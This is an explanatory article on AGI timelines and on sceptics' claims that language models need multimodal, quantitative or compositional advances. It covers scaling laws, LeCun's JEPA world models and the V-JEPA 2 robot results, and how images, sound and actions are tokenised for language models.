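# AGI timelines and the argument that language models need multimodal, quantitative and compositional advances first

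## What an AGI timeline forecasts and what the sceptics say is missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it, or some related milestone, will arrive. Published timelines range from a few years to about a century. Much of the disagreement is about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some forecasters expect AGI to come from more of the same work that produced today's models. Sceptics say these models lack experience of the physical world, a reliable grasp of quantities, or the ability to combine known parts in new ways.

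A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text well but is not much use as an assistant. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. His counterpart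 at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, puts more weight on pretraining. In his view, the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast worth debating includes a milestone, a probability, a year and some conditions. "AGI by 2035" includes only the milestone and the year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035, which makes 2035 her median date. She might give it a 10% or a 30% chance in the next three years, and for many purposes that is the probability that matters, but nobody can work it out from the median. She is probably also assuming that no war cuts off the supply of chips and no treaty halts the largest training runs.

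Benjamin Todd argues in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, 2025; updated October 2026) that spending on computing power and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Unless AI can sustain its own progress by then, progress will slow. If he is right, the probability of AGI arriving is concentrated in the next few years. If it has not arrived by 2033, there is reason to expect a long wait.

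Most of the difficulty with AGI timelines comes from defining AGI. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within hours Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and also criticises Marcus for shifting the debate from a definition of AGI he had helped to write to ten requirements from a bet, several of them closer to superintelligence.

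### Which tasks count

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, gives the most detailed definition available. A system is AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it tests come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human cognition that psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI. People can score a model by hand, using adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to humans.

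| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained came from sight and hearing. The leading models have not been text-only for some time, and a sceptic who describes them that way is describing the models of 2023. The storage row stands out because neither model could keep anything it had learned from one day to the next. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models on the definition's website, so 57 is the score of a system that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The scale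 also caps the marks for each ability. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so no later advance in mathematics can raise the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left motor skills and touch off their list, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with an older one of sixteen broad human abilities. Six of the sixteen are missing, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement and psychomotor skill. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind's researchers also focus on non-physical tasks, and grade systems against skilled people across a wide range of them. "Competent AGI" beats the 50th percentile of those people and "expert AGI" the 90th. In a 2025 update, the researchers still graded existing systems as "emerging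 AGI", the level below competent.

Other researchers give heavy weight to sensorimotor ability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) defines generality as half the average score on cognitive domains plus half the score on a single sensorimotor domain, with each domain marked 0, 0.5 or 1. A machine with perfect cognitive scores and a sensorimotor score of 0 gets 0.5 overall, though it could count as AGI on the Hendrycks list.

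The demand that AI must first learn from the physical world could mean that AGI has to perform physical tasks. Whether that is true depends on how AGI is defined, and a forecaster with a cognitive milestone can ignore it. The demand could also mean that purely mental work, such as planning or judging whether an event is plausible, depends on physical experience that text cannot supply. Evidence can settle this second claim. Even the Hendrycks list tests it a little, with visual reasoning items that include mentally folding a flat shape into a cube and choosing the path a zip should follow round a suitcase. GPT-5 scored zero out of two on that group.

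Two criticisms of the scoring matter for timelines. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because a very strong ability can hide one that is wholly absent. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so the geometric mean of its ten scores would be zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the ten-part structure is hard to narrow after the fact, since psychologists fixed it beforehand, but notes that it covers many domains without requiring transfer to new conditions. On-the-spot reasoning does test some novelty, but it is worth ten points out of a hundred, which a sceptic about generalisation will find rather low.

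Some forecasters avoid these problems by using narrower milestones, such as the "automated coder" in the AI 2027 forecast. Surveys of researchers use other wordings. A date forecast for one milestone cannot be applied to another without further argument.

### What scaling improves

The optimistic forecasts rely on scaling, which means improving models with more computation, data and known kinds of training, without a new basic design. Pretraining improves a model's loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to the fourth. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 3.0 if it is 0.05. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text, and lower is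 better.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula for how the loss falls:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for any model, however large, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by a finite network and finite data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Multiplying both N and D by ten would take roughly a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to about 1.81, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token would rise from 14% to 16%.

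That looks like a small improvement for a hundredfold increase in resources, but whether it is depends on what the model can do, which the formula does not predict. One can predict a loss of 1.81 quite well in advance and still have no idea whether a model at that loss will be able to do long multiplication or plan a journey. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The blogger thezvi (2026) reproduces the remark beside the graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

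In the same data, models with nearly equal losses differ widely in ability. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. (These losses come from OpenAI's own code and are not comparable with Chinchilla's or Anthropic's.) *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan interprets the loss as setting a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

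Pretraining still matters. Kaplan himself considers pretraining loss an excellent predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining, and progress in pretraining has recently sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. However, the test set is small, and thezvi mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the acceleration is a measurement artefact.

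### What scaling has come to include

In 2022, "scaling" mostly meant increasing the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D). Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, now lists four drivers of progress. The first is still larger base models. The others are reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason in long chains, more computation at answer time so the same model can generate more reasoning about each question, and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks with many steps.

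Much of the recent progress in language models has come from methods applied after pretraining. According to thezvi, this was true of almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best index score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning took hold. An argument that AGI is far off because gains from pretraining are slowing therefore overlooks most of the progress in those years, even if the slowdown is real.

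Raw computation explains less of the growth in AI capability than outsiders assumed. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that led the field, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, Faisal reports. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

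The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, since much of the gain may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data, and trained small models on every combination. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's threshold, so the ratio between the two gains may not hold for models near that threshold.

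Progress has more sources than the loss formula allows for, so a shortage in one of them need not stop it. But the claim that "scaling is enough" has also become harder to refute, because it now covers methods that a sceptic in 2022 could fairly have called new ideas.

### The three alleged gaps

Sceptics who point to a multimodal gap argue that text alone can't teach a model enough about the physical world. People learn how objects fall and how tools behave by watching and acting, and these sceptics think a model needs video, sensor data or robot actions to learn the same things. The best-known version of this argument is Yann LeCun's proposal to replace language models with world models learned from video. Leading models already take in images and sound, so the open question is whether adding those to a language model is enough or whether the basic design has to change.

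Critics see a quantitative gap in how language models handle numbers. A model processes "4,817" as tokens, much as it processes words, and can give a fluent but wrong answer. The critics conclude that work in chemistry, engineering or finance needs models trained on measurements and equations.

Compositional ability means combining known skills in new ways. Someone who can reverse a list and translate a word into French can do both in a row without having seen the two combined. Sceptics say language models often fail at such combinations unless their training data included something similar.

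"Composition" can also mean joining a language model to tools such as a calculator, a simulator or a program that checks proofs, and the two meanings are often confused. The combined system may multiply perfectly even if the model alone cannot, so its success is no evidence that the model combines what it has learned. An equally common mistake is to conclude that a model that fails a laboratory test without tools will also fail with them. Most AGI definitions apply to whatever system does the task. A forecaster has to decide whether the milestone refers to the model alone or to the model with its tools.

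### An argument in two steps

A sceptic who argues from any of these gaps that AGI will arrive late has to show that AGI requires an advance known methods will not deliver, and that this advance will take a long time. People tend to assume the second claim after arguing at length for the first.

Some invented numbers make the dependence plain. Let m be the probability that a new advance is necessary, s the chance of AGI by 2035 if known methods suffice, and r the chance by 2035 if the advance must come first. Then

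$$P(\text{AGI by 2035}) = (1-m)\,s + m\,r$$

For a fairly convinced sceptic with m = 0.7 and s = 0.8, the probability of AGI by 2035 is 59% if r is 0.5 and 31% if r is 0.1. Two forecasters who differ only in r therefore agree completely about what language models lack, but the one with the higher r has a median date before 2035 and the other has one after it.

Four sceptics reject language models as the route to AGI, but their timelines differ. François Chollet, who thinks the missing piece is program synthesis (having the machine write small programs to fit each new problem), has put AGI about five years off. Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta models the brain's cortex, said that a machine that thinks like a human was, optimistically, a few years away. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030. Yann LeCun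 said five to ten years if everything went well, but added that it almost certainly would not. On another occasion he said at least a decade and probably much more, which is the only late date among these estimates. Each of the four also backs a different replacement for language models, so if a single idea is missing, at least three of them are wrong about what it is. That is a reason to trust their short estimates less.

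Progress since 2023 includes an example for each side of the second step. Sceptics who said then that strong reasoning needed more than pretraining had a point. Reinforcement learning on long chains of working supplied what was missing, and in about a year OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3, a gain of 22 points on Anthropic's index at almost the same loss. Long-term memory storage is the opposite case, because GPT-4 scored zero on it and so did GPT-5 two and a half years later. It is not one of the three gaps that sceptics usually name.

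## LeCun's proposal to replace language models with world models learned from video

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out his alternative to language models. It begins by noting that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems are less reliable even after far more examples and trials. LeCun argues that the teenager already has a world model, meaning a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including after an action. She can predict that a car will skid if she takes a bend too fast, so she doesn't need thousands of trials to find out. He thinks infants learn most of this knowledge by watching, and that machines should learn it from video.

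### What he thinks language models cannot do

LeCun gave two reasons in 2022 why larger language models would not be enough. One is that their way of handling uncertainty works only for text. A language model can give every token a probability because its vocabulary is a finite list, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Developers can cut frames into patches and treat the patches as tokens, but then the model has to predict unpredictable details, such as ripples on a pond. The other is that planning means comparing courses of action and choosing the best, and he saw no mechanism for that in a network that outputs one token after another. He also thought much of common sense never gets into text.

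His examples have changed since then. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were bad at, and called the models doomed, partly because errors compound from token to token. In an April lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), he asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. He still maintains that agents built on language models do no real reasoning, but most of the failures he now points to are physical. He continues to advise anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports his explanation, at a conference in July, of why he considers them a dead end.

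The Hendrycks list doesn't count failing to fill a dishwasher against a system, so to persuade a forecaster whose AGI milestone is cognitive, LeCun needs the stronger claim that purely mental work also suffers without physical experience. Some evidence for this comes from a 2024 study, described by 蒋 (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi routes. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, which suggests that it had learned common routes without learning the map. This is the kind of failure LeCun describes, but it comes from one model trained on directions and is weak evidence about systems that can look at a map or call a route planner.

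LeCun added a complaint about training in an interview with Google's James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Developers improve language models by paying experts to write good answers and training on them. But the supply of possible questions is endless, so training always misses many uncommon ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can then get something basic wrong. He allowed that programs and mathematical proofs are different, because a computer can check them without a human grader. His older list of weaknesses is also most outdated in those two areas.

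### Counting the bytes

In the best-known part of his case, LeCun compares the data in a text training set with the data that reaches a small child through the eyes. He has used at least two versions of this comparison.

| | 2024 lecture | 2026 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Text, total bytes** | **2 × 10^13** | **0.9 × 10^14** |
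| Waking hours to age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| **Child, total bytes** | **1.1 × 10^15** | **1.1 × 10^14** |
| **Child's data divided by text** | **about 50** | **about 1.2** |

The child's sixteen thousand hours (about eleven a day) are 57.6 million seconds, and in that time two million fibres, each carrying one byte a second, deliver 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. At 250 words a minute for nine hours a day, a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text.

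In 2024 LeCun concluded that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than a language model. In 2026 he concluded that the child has seen only slightly more. Larger text datasets reduced the ratio by a factor of 4.5, and his lower estimate of how much data a nerve fibre carries reduced it by another factor of ten. He gives no reason for the lower estimate on the slides. The ratio is weak evidence because one assumption can change it tenfold. The comparison is still useful for showing that a child's visual input over four years and a language model's training text amount to roughly the same number of bytes.

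A common reply to LeCun is that video is highly redundant. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 10^14 bytes of sight hold far less than 10^14 bytes of information. This is true, but it weakens his argument less than it seems to. The retina compresses the image before it reaches the optic nerve. Text is also redundant. A model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 could in principle compress each token to about 2.8 bits, whereas LeCun counts 24. Self-supervised learning also needs some redundancy, because it trains a network to predict hidden parts of its data from the visible parts, which is possible only if the parts share information.

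Another reply is that text is condensed knowledge, because people have already observed and summarised the world. The ideal gas law, which LeCun likes to cite as a good abstraction, supports this reply. It predicts pressure from temperature without tracking the position of every molecule. No child would discover the law from four years of looking at things, but a textbook can give it in one line. A byte of text is probably worth far more than a byte of video for learning science, but the reverse is probably true for learning to load a dishwasher, because the relevant knowledge is too obvious for anyone to write down.

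People blind from birth are the hardest case for LeCun's argument. They receive almost nothing through the optic nerve, so by his count they have very little data, yet they reach full human intelligence. They do learn from touch, hearing and their own movement, which fits the weaker claim that a mind needs some contact with a world it can act in. But those senses use far fewer nerve fibres than sight, so the number of bytes can't be what matters. If a modest amount of the right experience is enough for a person, it might also be enough as an addition to a language model.

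Even if the byte count is entirely right, it only supports training on video, which a developer could do with a design much like that of today's models. LeCun's case for a different design depends on how a network should make predictions from video.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

Suppose a network has to predict the next frames of a video in which a car approaches a fork in the road, and in its training data some cars turned left and others right. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain that a network trained to make a single prediction learns to output the average of the possible futures, which for images is a blur. LeCun's remedy, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of the pixels.

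Training uses pairs of a context x (the car approaching the fork) and a target y (what happens next). An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x into a list of numbers called a representation, s_x. Another encoder turns y into s_y. These lists can preserve the car's position and speed while leaving out the trees and the texture of the pavement. A predictor then takes s_x and estimates s_y. It may also take a latent variable z, which stands for whatever the context leaves open, in this case left or right. The error, which LeCun calls the energy, is the distance D between the estimate and the real s_y, using whichever z fits best:

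$$F(x,y) = \min_{z} \; D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

Minimising this error alone can produce a useless solution. If both encoders output the same constant list for every input, the prediction is always perfect but the representation contains no information about the input. LeCun calls this collapse. His 2022 paper therefore requires s_x and s_y to hold as much information as possible about x and y, and z to hold as little as possible. Without the limit on z, the predictor could ignore the context and copy the answer from z.

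Researchers prevent collapse in two main ways. The first is to make the target come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Meta's V-JEPA 2 uses this method, with the training objective

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\Delta_y}\ \big\| P_\phi\big(\Delta_y,\ E_\theta(x)\big) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\|_1$$

Here y is a video and x is the same video with some patches hidden. E is the encoder, with weights θ, and P is the predictor, with weights φ. The markers Δ_y show where the hidden patches were. The bar over θ means that the target encoder's weights are a moving average of the main encoder's past weights, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training adjusts the prediction to fit the target, not the reverse. The double bars with a 1 add up the absolute differences over the hidden patches only. Methods in this family work well in practice, though LeCun admitted in 2024 that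 nobody completely understood why.

The alternative is to add a penalty for uninformative representations. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the objective of a recent model of this kind, LeWorldModel, which also includes actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\big\| P\big(E(o_k),\, g(a_k)\big) - E(o_{k+1}) \big\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(E)$$

Here o_k and a_k are the observation and action at step k, and g encodes the action. The first term is the squared error in predicting the representation of the next observation, averaged over the data set. The penalty R grows as the representations depart from a bell-shaped distribution spread evenly in all directions, so a constant output incurs a large penalty. λ sets the penalty's weight.

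Once such a model can predict the effects of actions, a robot can plan with it. The system encodes the current camera image as h_k and a picture of the desired result as h_g. With q_k for the current position of the arm, it looks for the sequence of T actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal:

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}}\ \big\| P(a_{1:T};\, q_k, h_k) - h_g \big\|_1$$

In V-JEPA 2, the search begins with several hundred random action sequences. The program runs each one through the predictor, keeps the few that end nearest the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again. LeCun says language models lack this kind of search, which needs no trial and error in the real world.

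For longer tasks, LeCun proposes a stack of world models. In his usual example, someone in a New York office wants to be in Paris. The top level plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, while a lower level plans to go down to the street and hail a taxi. Each level sets the goals for the level beneath it. A separate module, the configurator, is supposed to divide a task into subgoals. In 2022 LeCun called it the most mysterious part of the design and left open how it could learn to do this. He expected the whole programme to take many years.

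### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, tried the idea on real robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Then they froze the encoder and trained a separate 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings from Droid, a public data set. The recordings had no labels for the task or whether the attempt succeeded. The team ran the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with a single ordinary camera and no further training.

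The Meta team ran each task ten times in each of the two laboratories, and the figures are averages over both. For comparison, the team used Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Octo's developers had trained it on over a million robot recordings, and the Meta team trained it further on all of Droid.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
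| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for so little robot data, but the numbers are rough. The arm did better at picking up a box and placing it than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Small samples may partly explain this, and the arm also got more help on the longer task. Assran and colleagues supplied pictures of the arm holding the object, the object near its destination and the finished job, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. So people did the part of the planning that LeCun assigns to the upper levels of his hierarchy. The team also adjusted the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

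A second comparison is relevant to LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. The team adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to plan in the same way, and compared it with V-JEPA 2-AC in one laboratory. Cosmos failed every trial of picking up and placing a cup or a box, while V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. The two tied at 20% on grasping the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many candidates, but at that speed a pick-and-place with 18 planning steps still needs nearly five minutes of computing. The test shows that predicting representations takes much less computing. It leaves open how well a video generator could do after years of tuning, since nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, as far as Assran and colleagues knew.

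V-JEPA 2 was trained on about sixty times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. Its results on cooking videos suggest that hours of video alone are not enough. It beat earlier systems at predicting what a person would do one second later, but the right answer was among its five best guesses only 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, against 27.6% for an earlier system built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its accuracy fell when it predicted further ahead. A child has other advantages, such as choosing where to look and handling what she sees, and these may matter more than the quantity of video.

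Scaling up JEPA improved its accuracy modestly. On six image and video recognition tests, going from 2 million to 22 million videos added one percentage point to average accuracy, and going from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5. Longer training and higher resolution brought the total gain to four points, for a score of 88.2%. Clips longer than 16 seconds brought no further improvement. The experiment was small by the standards of language models. Based on the paper's figures, the largest training run would take a single graphics processor roughly seven years, but a large data centre could do it in about an hour. Since this work didn't try JEPA at the scale of a leading language model, the results don't show that it fails at that scale.

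### Results since V-JEPA 2

In early 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) described these models' planning performance as "promising yet still limited". Much of the work since has gone into making them easier to train. Earlier methods needed several loss terms or a pretrained encoder, and could collapse if the terms were badly balanced. *LeWorldModel* (2026), from March, trains from raw pixels with only the two terms in the objective above. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* has since used it to plan longer robot tasks, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the general approach to driving.

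The most relevant recent paper for LeCun's programme may be *H-JEPA* (October 2026), which trains a hierarchy of world models end to end for visual planning. In 2022, LeCun's first open question was whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. An end-to-end method took four years, and it is still far from being able to plan the trip to Paris.

Other results are less encouraging. The Montreal institute Mila describes DexWM, a world model for hand movements that learned from over 900 hours of video. Its developers found that predicting visual features was not enough for fine finger control, and had to add a separate training term for the position of the hand. This slightly weakens the hope that prediction alone will pick out what matters. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that a version of JEPA that can represent several possible futures, as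 the fork in the road requires, has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the preprints that LeCun's circle released in late May support the JEPA training target but show that current models are brittle.

According to 蒋, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that "world model" has become a label for everything today's AI lacks, and that researchers have not agreed on what such a model should represent. No one knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. The experiments so far don't test this, since they cover only robot arms, driving and short video clips.

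### AMI Labs

LeCun announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and was soon raising money for a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. Smith (2025) reported in December that he was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion for the company, which had not yet launched. On 10 March 2026 AMI announced that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. The company is based in Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore, and LeCun is its executive chairman.

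AMI Labs' published plans contain few dates. According to its investor pitch deck (AMI Labs, 2025), the company starts as a research laboratory and builds a video model, then collects data with industrial partners, and then develops products. LeCun hopes for industrial use in 2027, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, which also mentions non-binding agreements with the technology company G42. In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads AMI's work on world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

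LeCun considers AGI a meaningless term because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. He does expect machines to match people in every domain eventually, which is a separate milestone from industrial use. In the interview with Manyika, he said that matching people would first take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and he dismissed the idea that a small team working in secret could do it within a few years.

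### What would settle the question

LeCun says any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher without having practised, which suggests a test of his approach. It would be a large success if a world model trained mostly on video could do this in unfamiliar homes, with no demonstrations and no pictures of the intermediate steps. It would show that language models are a dead end only if systems built on them failed at the same job with comparable video, robot data and computing power, and kept failing as developers increased all three.

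LeCun's claim would be wrong by his own test if a system built on a language model were the first to clear a table. For forecasters who define their milestone by cognitive ability, it would also be wrong if such a system matched people across mental tasks before robots could clear a table reliably. The progress he conceded between 2024 and 2026, in code and mathematics, points toward this second outcome.

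Either result might fail to change many minds, because people can change what they mean by "language model". LeCun told Manyika that systems that generate many answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He could say the same of almost any successful successor to today's models. People betting on the claim should first agree whether a language model trained by reinforcement learning and given tools and a camera still counts as one.

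JEPA may also end up being combined with language models. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model, and the combined system got leading scores among models of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. If JEPA turns out to be most useful as a component of such systems, LeCun will have been right about how machines should learn to see but wrong to tell researchers to give up on language models. AGI could then arrive fairly soon after the component works, because researchers would not have to rebuild language, mathematics and coding abilities in a new kind of model.

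A forecaster who thinks world models must replace language models should give a lower chance of AGI by 2035. JEPA was proposed in 2022, and by 2025 it could pick up cups when people supplied the subgoals. Researchers are still working out how to train the hierarchy. This progress has been slow, but budgets were small. AMI has a billion dollars, and its progress will show how much of the slowness was due to a lack of money.

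## Adding images, sound and action to language models

Most developers have taken an easier route than LeCun's. They keep the language model and train it on pictures, sound and sometimes robot movements as well as text. The basic design stays the same, because a network that predicts tokens can learn from any data that a program can turn into tokens. If this training is enough, someone can accept everything LeCun says about the limits of text and still expect AGI soon.

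### Turning pictures, sound and movement into tokens

DeepMind's Gato was an early demonstration. Reed and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network of 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Words took the token numbers from 0 to 31,999. For images, a program cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network converted every square into a list of numbers that entered the main network where a word's list would go. Motor commands went into 1,024 equal bins. A command x, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, became

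$$\text{token} = 32000 + \left\lfloor 1024 \cdot \frac{x+1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

so a command of 0.3 became token 32,665. In training, Gato predicted the next token of text or action, as a language model does. On the robot, a program converted the predicted tokens back into commands. Gato passed half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

Speech takes many more tokens to represent as audio than as text. Meta's EnCodec (2022), a neural network that compresses audio, divides each second into 75 frames. At a low-quality setting, it uses two tokens per frame, or 150 tokens a second. At a normal speaking pace, the words spoken in a second take only three or four tokens as text.

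Later robot models, known as vision-language-action models, kept Gato's idea and added far more pretraining. Google's RT-2 (2023) represented robot commands as text tokens and trained on them alongside images and captions from the web. It succeeded 62% of the time in situations missing from its robot data, compared with 32% for a predecessor without that web training. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) represents commands as continuous values instead of sorting them into bins. It adds a smaller network to a model that handles images and text. In ten steps, the smaller network refines random numbers into the arm's next 50 commands.

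### Joint training and attached encoders

A developer can train on all the kinds of data together, or attach an image encoder to a finished language model. LLaVA (2023) is a simple example of attachment. Its encoder came from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned to match images to their captions. For a batch of n pairs, with u for an image's representation and v for a caption's, CLIP's training minimises

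$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

together with the same loss in the other direction, from captions to images. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption out of the batch, and τ sets how sharply the model has to choose. LLaVA's developers then trained a matrix that converts the encoder's output into the form of word tokens. The weakness of this method is that the encoder needs to preserve only what helps to tell captions apart, and captions rarely mention whether two lines cross.

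Attaching separate speech models to a language model also loses information. In ChatGPT's first voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-4 answered in text, and another model read the answer aloud, so GPT-4 never received the user's tone of voice. In 2024 OpenAI replaced the three models with GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound, and the average delay fell from 5.4 seconds to 0.32.

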